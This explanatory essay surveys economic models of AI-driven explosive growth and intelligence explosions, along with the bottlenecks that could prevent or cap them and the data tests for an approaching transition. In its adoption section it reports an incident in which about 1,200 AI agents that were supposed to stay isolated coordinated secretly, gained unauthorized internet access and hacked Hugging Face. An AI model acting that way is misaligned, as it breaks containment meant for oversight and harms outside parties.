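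Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop. If computer programs can do research, a richer society can get more researchers by paying for more computers, without waiting for its population to grow. The extra research would make society richer still. The programs would not have to be much cleverer than people, as long as more money bought more useful research. Hyperbolic growth could then resume until something else became scarce.

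If this argument is right, growth could accelerate again even though von Foerster's date has passed, but there would be no reason to trust any date from the old curve. The population figures show how quickly the loop ran when it worked through births, not when machines will be able to do research or how much of that research extra money will buy.

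## How could AI cause the next acceleration?

AI could speed up growth by restoring the old loop between output, people and ideas, with machines in place of the extra people. Davidson's 2021 study of explosive growth dates the end of that loop to about 1880, when families in the leading economies began having fewer children as they grew richer. If AI systems could do both ordinary jobs and research, a richer society could build more of them.

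That could make growth accelerate, but new ideas also get harder to find, so a growing research workforce may make progress no faster than a small one did. Much of the recent work on AI and growth is about which effect would be stronger.

### Machines that do the work of people

Davidson's study also has an argument that doesn't depend on the history of population. In the standard models of modern growth, investment alone can't keep an economy growing, because once every worker has enough machines to run, another machine adds little. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears.

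Suppose output rises with the cube root of the number of machines when the number of workers is fixed. Ten times as many machines then produce only 2.15 times as much. If the machines need no workers, ten times as many produce ten times as much.

Now suppose the country has machines worth three years of output, and each year it invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its machines to wear. Investment adds 8.3% to the stock of machines and wear removes 5%, so the stock grows by 3.3% a year. If the machines can replace workers, output keeps growing at 3.3% a year too, even without new people or new ideas. In an ordinary economy, this growth would fade as the machines outnumbered the people available to run them.

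New ideas then make growth faster. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, investment adds 16.7% a year instead of 8.3%, and growth rises to 11.7%. Growth reaches 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when each machine produces 4.2 times as much as at the start. These figures are invented for illustration. When capital can replace labour, a one-off improvement in technology permanently raises the growth rate instead of only raising the level of output.

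Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and he found stagnation highly plausible too. Respondents to the most recent expert survey he could find expected neither. They expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and every one of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and the survey showed them growth rates for the twentieth century only and did not mention advanced AI. It is therefore good evidence of what economists expect by default, but little evidence of what they would expect if machines could do most jobs.

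### Ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It found that research effort was rising substantially across a range of industries, products and firms, while research productivity was falling sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

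Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes their estimate that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. To keep income per person growing at the same pace, the country must double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5.3% a year.

The number of researchers can't keep rising at the same pace indefinitely, because population growth is slowing and the share of people who work in research can't increase forever. This is why Davidson takes stagnation seriously. If steady growth has depended on a rising number of researchers, adding fewer should slow it.

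AI could remove the shortage of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. They estimate that if AI systems did all the research on AI, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand this AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The paper has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

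### The research equation

Whether such a workforce would speed up progress depends on two numbers in an equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors:

dA/dt = c·E^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, in this case the quality of AI software, E is research effort, and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = c·E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures the gain from more effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, unless research effort increases.

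With a fixed number of researchers, progress therefore keeps slowing down. For growth to stay constant, E^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If research effort grows at a rate n, this means that λ·n = β·g, or

g = (λ/β)·n = r·n

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. If r is 0.5, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year makes technology grow by 2% a year.

When AI does all the research, its own progress determines how fast research effort grows. Suppose that the number of computers is fixed and that A measures how efficiently the software uses them. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E = k·A, where k is another constant. Putting this into the growth rate gives

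g = c·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

This is the same hyperbolic equation that Roodman fitted to world output, with a scale exponent B of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next and A becomes infinite at a finite date. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising. Starting with more AI researchers makes k larger and progress faster, but it doesn't change which path the software follows.

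The step E = k·A is easy to justify if research makes AI systems cheaper to run. It is harder to justify if research makes them more capable, because that requires an estimate of how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to A, which they call "potentially questionable". Ord thinks the version based on efficiency gains describes a labour explosion, since it produces ever more workers of the same ability. He regards that version as a rough lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

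### A singularity in 17 months

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through an example with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and software that doubles in quality every 4.5 months. These values give r = 1.39 and B = 0.39. A doubling time of 4.5 months is a growth rate of ln 2/4.5, or 15.4% a month. The formula for the time left before a singularity then gives

1/(B × g₀) = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = about 16.7 months

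Li and colleagues took the values from Chan and colleagues, who also arrive at 17 months, but as the time until software progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that each later one takes 76% (2^−0.39) as long as the one before.

| Doublings completed | Length of the latest doubling | Time since the start | Speed of progress (start = 1) |
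|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.6 months | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.2 months | 15.2 months | 5.1 |
| 9 | 16 days | 17.3 months | 11.4 |
| Endless | – | 19.0 months | no limit |

By this method, the singularity comes after 19 months. The other calculation puts it earlier because it uses 15.4% a month as the initial growth rate. Progress then accelerates during the first doubling, which takes only 3.9 months. Both calculations start from the point when AI does all the research on AI, so neither gives a calendar date.

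Chan and colleagues add that at ten times the speed, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. That applies only to software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If that is right and the stock of computers stops growing, software progress at ten times the speed would make overall AI progress five times as fast as it has been recently, and a year's worth would take about ten weeks.

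Li and colleagues also model improvements that arrive at random times. Chance then affects when the singularity comes, but whether it comes still depends only on whether r is above 1. If progress consists of many improvements of 1% each, the singularity comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. They present these figures as illustrations of their mathematics, not as forecasts.

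### How good are the estimates?

The values of λ and β are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by counting the different authors who had published in each subfield, and progress by training efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given standard. The 4.5 months is also a doubling time for training efficiency.

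The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges for the three subfields are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above 1. If β stays at 1.01 and growth starts at 15.4% a month, the singularity is 7 months away with an r of 1.9 and 32 months away with an r of 1.2. With an r of 0.73 there is no singularity, and each doubling takes 21% longer than the last.

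The estimate of 1.40 for λ looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other far more than they duplicated each other's work. A likely reason, which Chan and colleagues mention, is that computing power grew rapidly in the same years as the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers.

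Because λ and β are estimated from the same data, we can't simply set λ to 1 and leave β at 1.01, which would lower r to 0.99 and remove the acceleration. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, g = r·n, so we can estimate only r, the ratio λ/β, from the data. If r is 1.39 and λ is 1, then β is 0.72, B falls to 0.28 and the singularity is 23 months away. Historical data may therefore be better evidence of whether progress would accelerate than of how quickly.

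A larger problem appears when we apply the equation to the moment of full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way.

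If automation increased research effort a thousandfold, a λ of 1.40 would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and software that took 4.5 months to double in quality would double every 12 minutes. Nobody expects this, since a single training run can take three months. The 17-month calculation avoids this result only because it starts from today's pace, as if the new researchers had not yet made any difference. Chan and colleagues warn that the evidence for such equations comes from growth of a few per cent a year, and that the equations may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour. This is a serious weakness because full automation would bring such an increase in labour.

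Some likely errors make r too low instead. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a system's main training, such as giving it better tools. A more capable system may also be worth more than the equation allows, if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill think the whole debate rests on weaker data than most people realize, and they want experiments to replace the historical estimates. Two researchers at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop.

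### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Software progress might not be able to accelerate on its own, but it could with help from other industries. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software can help design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

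A simplified version shows how the loops combine. Suppose that r for software is only 0.8, so progress slows down when the number of computers is fixed. Suppose also that each doubling of software quality, A, leads to 32% more computing power through higher output and better chips. Computing power is then proportional to A^0.4. The number of AI researchers is proportional to software quality times computing power, or A^1.4. The same substitution as before gives a growth rate proportional to A^(1.4λ−β), which increases with A if 1.4 × r is above 1. Here it is 1.12, so progress accelerates.

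In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to recent trends in AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The six years start once AI is doing that much of the work. The result holds even if some tasks resist automation, as long as automation of the rest spreads quickly enough.

This result does not independently support the one in Chan and colleagues' paper. Tom Davidson and the economist Anton Korinek are co-authors of both papers, and both models use the same kind of research equation. If that equation fails when research effort grows very fast, both results are in doubt.

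### The time each round takes

Ord objects to the singularity in these models, not to the acceleration. He writes the equation as dA/dt = k·A^r, so his r is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, instead of the ratio λ/β. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 the two are almost equal, at 1.390 and 1.386, but only because β is close to 1. If λ were 0.7 and β 0.5, the ratio would be 1.4 and Ord's exponent 1.2. Both are above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, so under either definition the equation has a singularity when r is above 1.

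The equation treats progress as continuous, as if AI researchers put every small gain to use immediately. In practice AI improves in rounds. Researchers, human or artificial, develop an improvement, build it into a new system and set that system to work on the next improvement. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If it never falls below three months, at most five rounds can finish in 17 months. Each round makes a finite improvement, so the total improvement over those 17 months is finite too.

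A true singularity requires the rounds of improvement to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. As with doubling times, halving the length each round is fast enough, but dividing the first length by 2, 3, 4 and so on is not. Ord found that the size of each improvement matters much less. If the rounds shorten fast enough, adding the same amount in each one is enough to reach infinity.

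The doubling time of software quality can shrink even if the generation time, the length of each round of improvement, stays the same. Suppose that each round takes three months and squares the quality, from 2 to 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536. The first round contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight. The doubling time falls from three months to about eleven days within a year and continues towards zero, but the quality is finite at every date.

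Li and colleagues tested Ord's point on the equation from their example. They assumed that new software starts to contribute to research only after a fixed delay, and proved that any delay, however short, removes the singularity, though growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the total number of doublings is multiplied by λ/β over each delay period, so with a three-month delay it grows by about 39% every three months.

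Ord thinks the generation time is highly unlikely to shrink to zero. An AI system may need only seconds to rewrite the software that organizes its own work, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that AI progress would start out exponential at a human pace, accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. Until it levels off, this path looks more like one of Hanson's changes of growth regime than like Roodman's single accelerating curve.

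His argument leaves plenty of room for a dramatic acceleration, since the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe needs only nine doublings. But it makes their timetable harder to meet. The ninth doubling in the table takes 16 days, so if a round takes three months, each round at that stage would have to produce more than five doublings. Chan and colleagues suggest developers could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one each time, but they don't know how much progress that would allow.

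### Faster AI and a faster economy

In the research equation, A is the quality of AI software. After nine doublings, the software is 512 times as good by the modeller's chosen measure, but economic output might have grown a great deal by then or hardly at all.

Some measures of AI could even become infinite without much effect. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes at some kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%.

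Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion might not speed up technology in general. AI could surpass people in mathematics or computer security long before it did so in other fields. Even AI that surpassed people at everything would have to wait for experiments, specialized materials and regulators.

Conversely, the economy could accelerate without an intelligence explosion. Davidson's argument about capital requires only machines that can do most jobs, including physical ones, at a reasonable cost. Ordinary technical progress would be enough to raise growth this way, though it might take a long time.

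In the earlier example, growth reached 30% once each machine produced 4.2 times as much as at the start. That takes 144 years if output per machine rises by 1% a year, and 15 years if it rises by 10%. An intelligence explosion could cause the faster rise, but only if the AI researchers also improved the machines that grow food, put up buildings and make other machines.

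## What could prevent or limit the acceleration?

An obstacle to AI-driven growth could stop an acceleration, delay it or cap it. If it stopped the acceleration, growth would stay near its present pace. A delay would change only when the acceleration began. A cap would let growth speed up but limit how fast it became or how long the faster growth lasted. If the cap took effect within a few years, the world would be richer but not in a new growth regime.

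### Tasks that still need people

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out a standard model of bottlenecks in their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treated production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over from people. Every task in the model is essential, so the tasks machines can't do limit output, however cheap the others become.

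Suppose a factory's product goes through ten stages, with ten workers at each, and the factory makes 100 units a day. Machines then take over nine of the stages at no cost and with unlimited speed. If the 90 displaced workers go home, the ten people at the last stage still finish 100 units a day, so output doesn't rise. If all 90 move to the last stage, the factory makes 1,000 units a day. Automating 90% of the work has then raised output tenfold, and better machines at those nine stages can't raise it further.

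That limit doesn't rule out a period of very fast growth. If output rises tenfold over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 3% a year, it grows by about 30% a year, or 11% if the same rise takes thirty years. Once the rise is over, output grows only as fast as people improve at the last stage.

If the share of work that needs people keeps shrinking, the limit keeps rising. This would happen, for example, if machines took over one percentage point of the original work each year and the displaced workers always moved to what remained. The limit is twentyfold when 5% of the work still needs people and a hundredfold when 1% does.

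| Share of work that still needs people | Growth in output that year |
|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 49% | 2% |
| Falls from 10% to 9% | 11% |
| Falls from 4% to 3% | 33% |
| Falls from 2% to 1% | 100% |

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments on both sides, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find the same pattern in a more general model. Steady automation produces slow growth at first and very fast growth at the end, because the last unautomated tasks hold back all the others. Bottlenecks therefore only delay an acceleration when the share of unautomated tasks can shrink to nothing, but they cap it if that share stops shrinking at, for example, 5%.

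### How easily tasks replace one another

Few industries combine tasks in strictly fixed proportions. A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis might manage with fewer nurses per patient. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, the proportions are fixed, and if it is one or above, an unlimited amount of any one task would make output unlimited.

Suppose a share f of equally important tasks still needs people, and all the others become free and unlimited. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

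(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

If they don't move, it rises by a factor of only

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

These are the results when 10% of tasks still need people:

| σ | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no gain | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks comes from people using different parts of this table. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the workers move, and illustrate the effect with a σ of 0.5 and a hundredfold gain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prefer a σ of 0.3 and assume that the workers stay where they are. They calculate that if machines did all cognitive work, which makes up about a third of the US economy by value, and did it with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth.

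That gain is surprisingly small for making half of all labour free, but the calculation assumes that the displaced half of the workforce does nothing else. If they moved into manual jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same equation would give a gain of about 48%.

The evidence on σ is indirect. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. Those estimates partly reflect firms' ability to automate more tasks, so σ, which measures substitution between tasks, is probably lower. That favours Jones and Tonetti's figure, although neither figure comes from an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

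### Weak links in past and future growth

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a desktop computer. It now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

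Jones and Tonetti looked for weak links in the history of American business and estimate that, since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had kept improving at that pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Most of that growth therefore came from machines taking over more tasks.

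The paper relies on ChatGPT for which tasks were automated in which year, and calls the result a "heroic measurement". If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulated a future in which AI also automates research. If machines keep improving at the pace of US business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. Over the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether people keep 3% of the tasks forever or none.

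If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. This projection starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early.

Even the slow version ends in a large acceleration. Jones and Tonetti measure the total strength of the feedback between output, ideas and automation with a number, Φ. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. When it is below 1 and the share of tasks needing people shrinks towards zero, growth in income per person eventually settles at

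Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. In the slow version Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get there. With a Φ of 0.90 it would reach only 9%. The long-run forecast therefore depends on small differences in a number that the available data can't determine precisely.

In this model, weak links eventually stop mattering unless some tasks can never be automated. Jones and Tonetti mention calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class as tasks that people will probably keep doing for at least several decades. If people kept some essential tasks permanently, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at them. That rate is 0.5% a year in the simulations, which is slower than growth today.

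In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to the model's assumption that new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern. He argues that companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them up, since solving it would be the most profitable. He also suggests that the model include digital workers, whose numbers would grow through investment. He hasn't built such a model, and he admits that proposing changes is much easier than making them work.

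Other models can produce either result. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data never wears out, improves the machines and lets them take over more tasks. Growth becomes infinite at a finite date, even though the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) allows for essential physical tasks that can't be automated at any finite cost, so people keep working however much computing power there is. Each result depends on an assumption about the tasks that are hardest to automate, and Chan and colleagues point out that we have no data on which tasks those will be.

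### Limits on self-improvement

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would require intelligence to grow rapidly through many rounds of improvement, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given. Ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and resources run short. Enormous increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance, as in chess.

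Thorstad also criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 defence of the singularity, which relies on the idea that more intelligent systems will be proportionately better at designing their successors. If improvement stays proportional and each generation of AI is 10% better than the last, the fiftieth is 117 times as good as the original system. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, no generation is ever more than about 21% better than the original.

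The best reply is that researchers can measure how fast research gets harder. By Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, an AI workforce would grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty, although their ranges are wide enough to include the opposite result. The evidence from chess also depends on the scale used to measure progress. A 400-point rating advantage means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in a program's rating is an exponential rise in its odds against a fixed opponent.

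Thorstad's argument would stop an intelligence explosion if it is right, but machines that did most ordinary jobs could still make the economy accelerate.

A more direct estimate comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more human researchers or more computing power for training. Progress accelerates if

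a + b × c > 1

The number a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones. It is usually well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The number b is the percentage gain in capability from algorithms that are 1% better, and c is the percentage gain in research progress from AI that is 1% more capable. With invented values of 0.3 for a, 0.9 for b and 1 for c, the total, a + bc, is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If a shortage of computers for experiments halves c, the total falls to 0.75 and progress slows.

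Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point. That 9% is a rough estimate, based partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and there are signs that it is rising. These figures suggest that AI's improvements to AI research are too small to sustain an acceleration now but might become large enough.

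The need for experiments could keep the loop weak. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Training data is another constraint, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, AI systems can generate their own attempts and check them, but in biology they may have to wait for slower and more expensive laboratory results.

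These shortages could stop an explosion that depends on software alone. A broader acceleration could still come later, because higher output would pay for more computers and data.

### Chips, power and construction

Inputs that money can't quickly expand, such as land, could limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a fully automated economy would still accelerate if doubling the inputs that can be expanded, such as machines and AI workers, raised output by at least 60%. Doubling every input should roughly double output, so land and other fixed inputs could matter a good deal without preventing acceleration. The 60% threshold uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find.

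New factories, power stations and chip plants still take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so explosive growth would require double China's best pace. They think AI could help with the building. But China was copying technology that already existed elsewhere, so doubling its record is harder than it sounds.

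Robots may be a bigger problem. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the hardware and electricity for an AI worker would cost about $15,000. In their model, this is cheap enough for 30% growth if the economy invests a fifth of its output. The estimate leaves out robots. An industrial welding robot cost around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the economy would have to invest 83% of its output by the same formula. At those prices, physical work would prevent explosive growth, though robots would probably get much cheaper and could work longer hours than people.

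As a check, Erdil and Besiroglu used history to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the farming era and has met one major new bottleneck, the fall in population growth. From that they calculated a 40% chance of meeting another before growth becomes ten times faster again. The figure rests on a single event, and they lowered it because they thought their models suggested another bottleneck was less likely. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) still list electricity and capital among the things that could slow the growth of computing power.

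Shortages of this kind would mostly delay or cap an acceleration. Even if growth could never exceed China's best rate of 15% a year, it could still reach about five times the recent world average.

### Adoption, regulation and deliberate slowing

If companies took 80 years to adopt technology that eventually multiplied output by 10,000, growth would average 12% a year. That is well short of explosive but about four times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible delay. Over 35 years, the same gain would mean growth of 30% a year. If the eventual gain were only tenfold, 80 years of adoption would add less than 3 percentage points a year.

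Adoption has been very fast inside AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Adoption may be much slower elsewhere, since AI that scores well on tests often doesn't make a business more productive. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could also improve at the work that produces better AI without getting much better at the work other industries need.

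Unreliable AI could also delay adoption. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. A business that has to pay people to supervise such systems has not fully automated the work, and supervision will remain a bottleneck until the systems become more trustworthy.

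Governments could also limit growth by restricting the largest training runs or reserving some jobs for people. Forecasting models can easily omit such limits. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, leaves out rules that might reserve the work of lawyers and judges for people.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last, because the rewards for breaking them would be so large. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out anyway, and by the 1840s Britain had repealed the bans.

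Legal limits on computing power also become less effective as software improves. Research on image recognition found that the computing power needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a system that needed a thousand times the legal limit would need no more than the limit after 7 to 13 years.

The British bans failed because other countries wanted the technology. The case for slowing AI is different because everyone might benefit from avoiding a disaster. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion. Ord lists possible measures, including limits on how much AI may improve each month and compulsory pauses when it reaches certain levels of ability. Such measures would probably delay an acceleration, but to stop one they would have to cover every country able to build advanced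 AI and last indefinitely.

### Work that people want done by people

Chess programs beat every human player, but people still pay to watch human tournaments. They might also prefer human teachers and therapists, even if machines were just as good. As machine-made goods became cheaper, people would spend a larger share of their money on this kind of work, whose output can't grow much faster than the number of people doing it.

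Erdil and Besiroglu tested the objection under the unfavourable assumptions that people want humans to do a quarter of all work and that σ is only a third. Output still rises eightfold if the displaced workers move into those jobs, but only doubles if none of them do. They think people would more realistically reserve 5% to 10% of work for one another, which would allow much larger gains.

A preference for human work would cap measured output, but growth could still accelerate before reaching that cap. The preference might not limit physical change at all, because factories, energy use and armies could keep expanding while people spent most of their money on work done by other people.

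### Combining the odds

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how likely each of nine objections was to block explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Inputs that can't expand quickly | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | 10–33% |
| AI that doesn't reliably do what people want | 10–33% |
| Official statistics that miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% |
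| Preference for human work | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies that didn't raise growth | 1–10% |
| Ultimate physical limits | 1–10% |

They dismiss the comparison with earlier technologies because electricity and computers never allowed investment to multiply labour itself. If AI able to do most or all work arrives this century, they consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%). They regard any estimate below 20% as unreasonable.

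Those individual ratings can also support a much lower estimate. If the nine obstacles were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. It would be about 27% if each of the more serious objections had a 20% chance of blocking it and each of the others had a 5% chance. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a higher figure because they expect the obstacles to be correlated. For instance, if intelligence is extremely useful, AI will both help people get around shortages and give governments stronger reasons not to restrict it. That is plausible, but they don't calculate how strong the correlation is.

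In their estimates, an obstacle also counts as successful if it holds growth just below 30%. Growth of 15% a year would not be explosive by their definition, but the world economy would double about every five years instead of every 23.

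## Would the data show a transition under way, and do they in 2026?

Growth of 15% a year would be obvious in any country's accounts, but the early stages of an acceleration would not. Suppose growth averages 3% and varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. It would take about 25 years of data to distinguish a permanent rise to 4% from random variation, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. A rise to 6% would take three years to detect, and a rise to 13% would stand out in the first year. Economists who want an earlier warning have to look at other figures as well.

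### Six tests for an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed the best-known tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which includes computers and software. If information capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1), it earns a growing share of all income. Growth then accelerates even if technology improves at a constant pace, because an economy can add capital much faster than workers. If the elasticity is below 1, growth eventually slows to the growth rate of the workforce.

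In his simulation, the workforce is fixed, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then reaches extreme rates after about 70 years. He counted an economy as having reached the singularity once it grew by more than 20% a year, below the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth.

The model implies six things that should happen on the way there, and he checked each against US data up to about 2015.

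| What should happen | What he found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed, but the singularity is about 100 years away |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Failed: the ratio had slowly fallen since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Passed, but the singularity is over 100 years away |
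| Gains that official statistics miss show up in other industries | Failed |

The last test addresses the view that statisticians overlook most of the benefits of computing. If they did, the industries that use computers would appear to be getting more productive for no visible reason, and he found no broad sign of this.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, counts four failures out of six. That count is slightly harsh, because the evidence was too weak to settle whether the elasticity, on which the whole model depends, is above or below 1.

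The dates come from extending past trends in a straight line. Capital's share of US income had risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and in the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when that share passes 80%. At the same pace, the share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The journal version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), kept the conclusion that the singularity is not near.

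The rise in capital's share is weak evidence in either direction. In the simulated economy, a share of 40% would rise by roughly 0.6 percentage points a year, which is close to the actual figure. But Nordhaus pointed out that some of the actual increase may come from housing or measurement errors. The extrapolation also depends on machines continuing to replace labour about as easily as they do now. If AI systems learned to do most jobs within a few years, the elasticity would rise, and extrapolating from older data would not predict that.

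### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now updates these tests every month. It follows 12 series for the United States, including three of the original six indicators. The lab dropped two because nobody publishes timely figures for them. It dropped the third, the ratio of capital to output, because an approaching singularity could push it either way. The ratio would rise if companies built many data centres before these raised output much, then fall later as each machine produced more. The ratio's result, one of the three failures in the original tests, was therefore not clearly a failure.

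In the edition of 1 July 2026, the ratings were as follows.

| Evidence of a transformation | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity and in total factor productivity; energy use; capital's share of electronics production; the highest such share in any industry |

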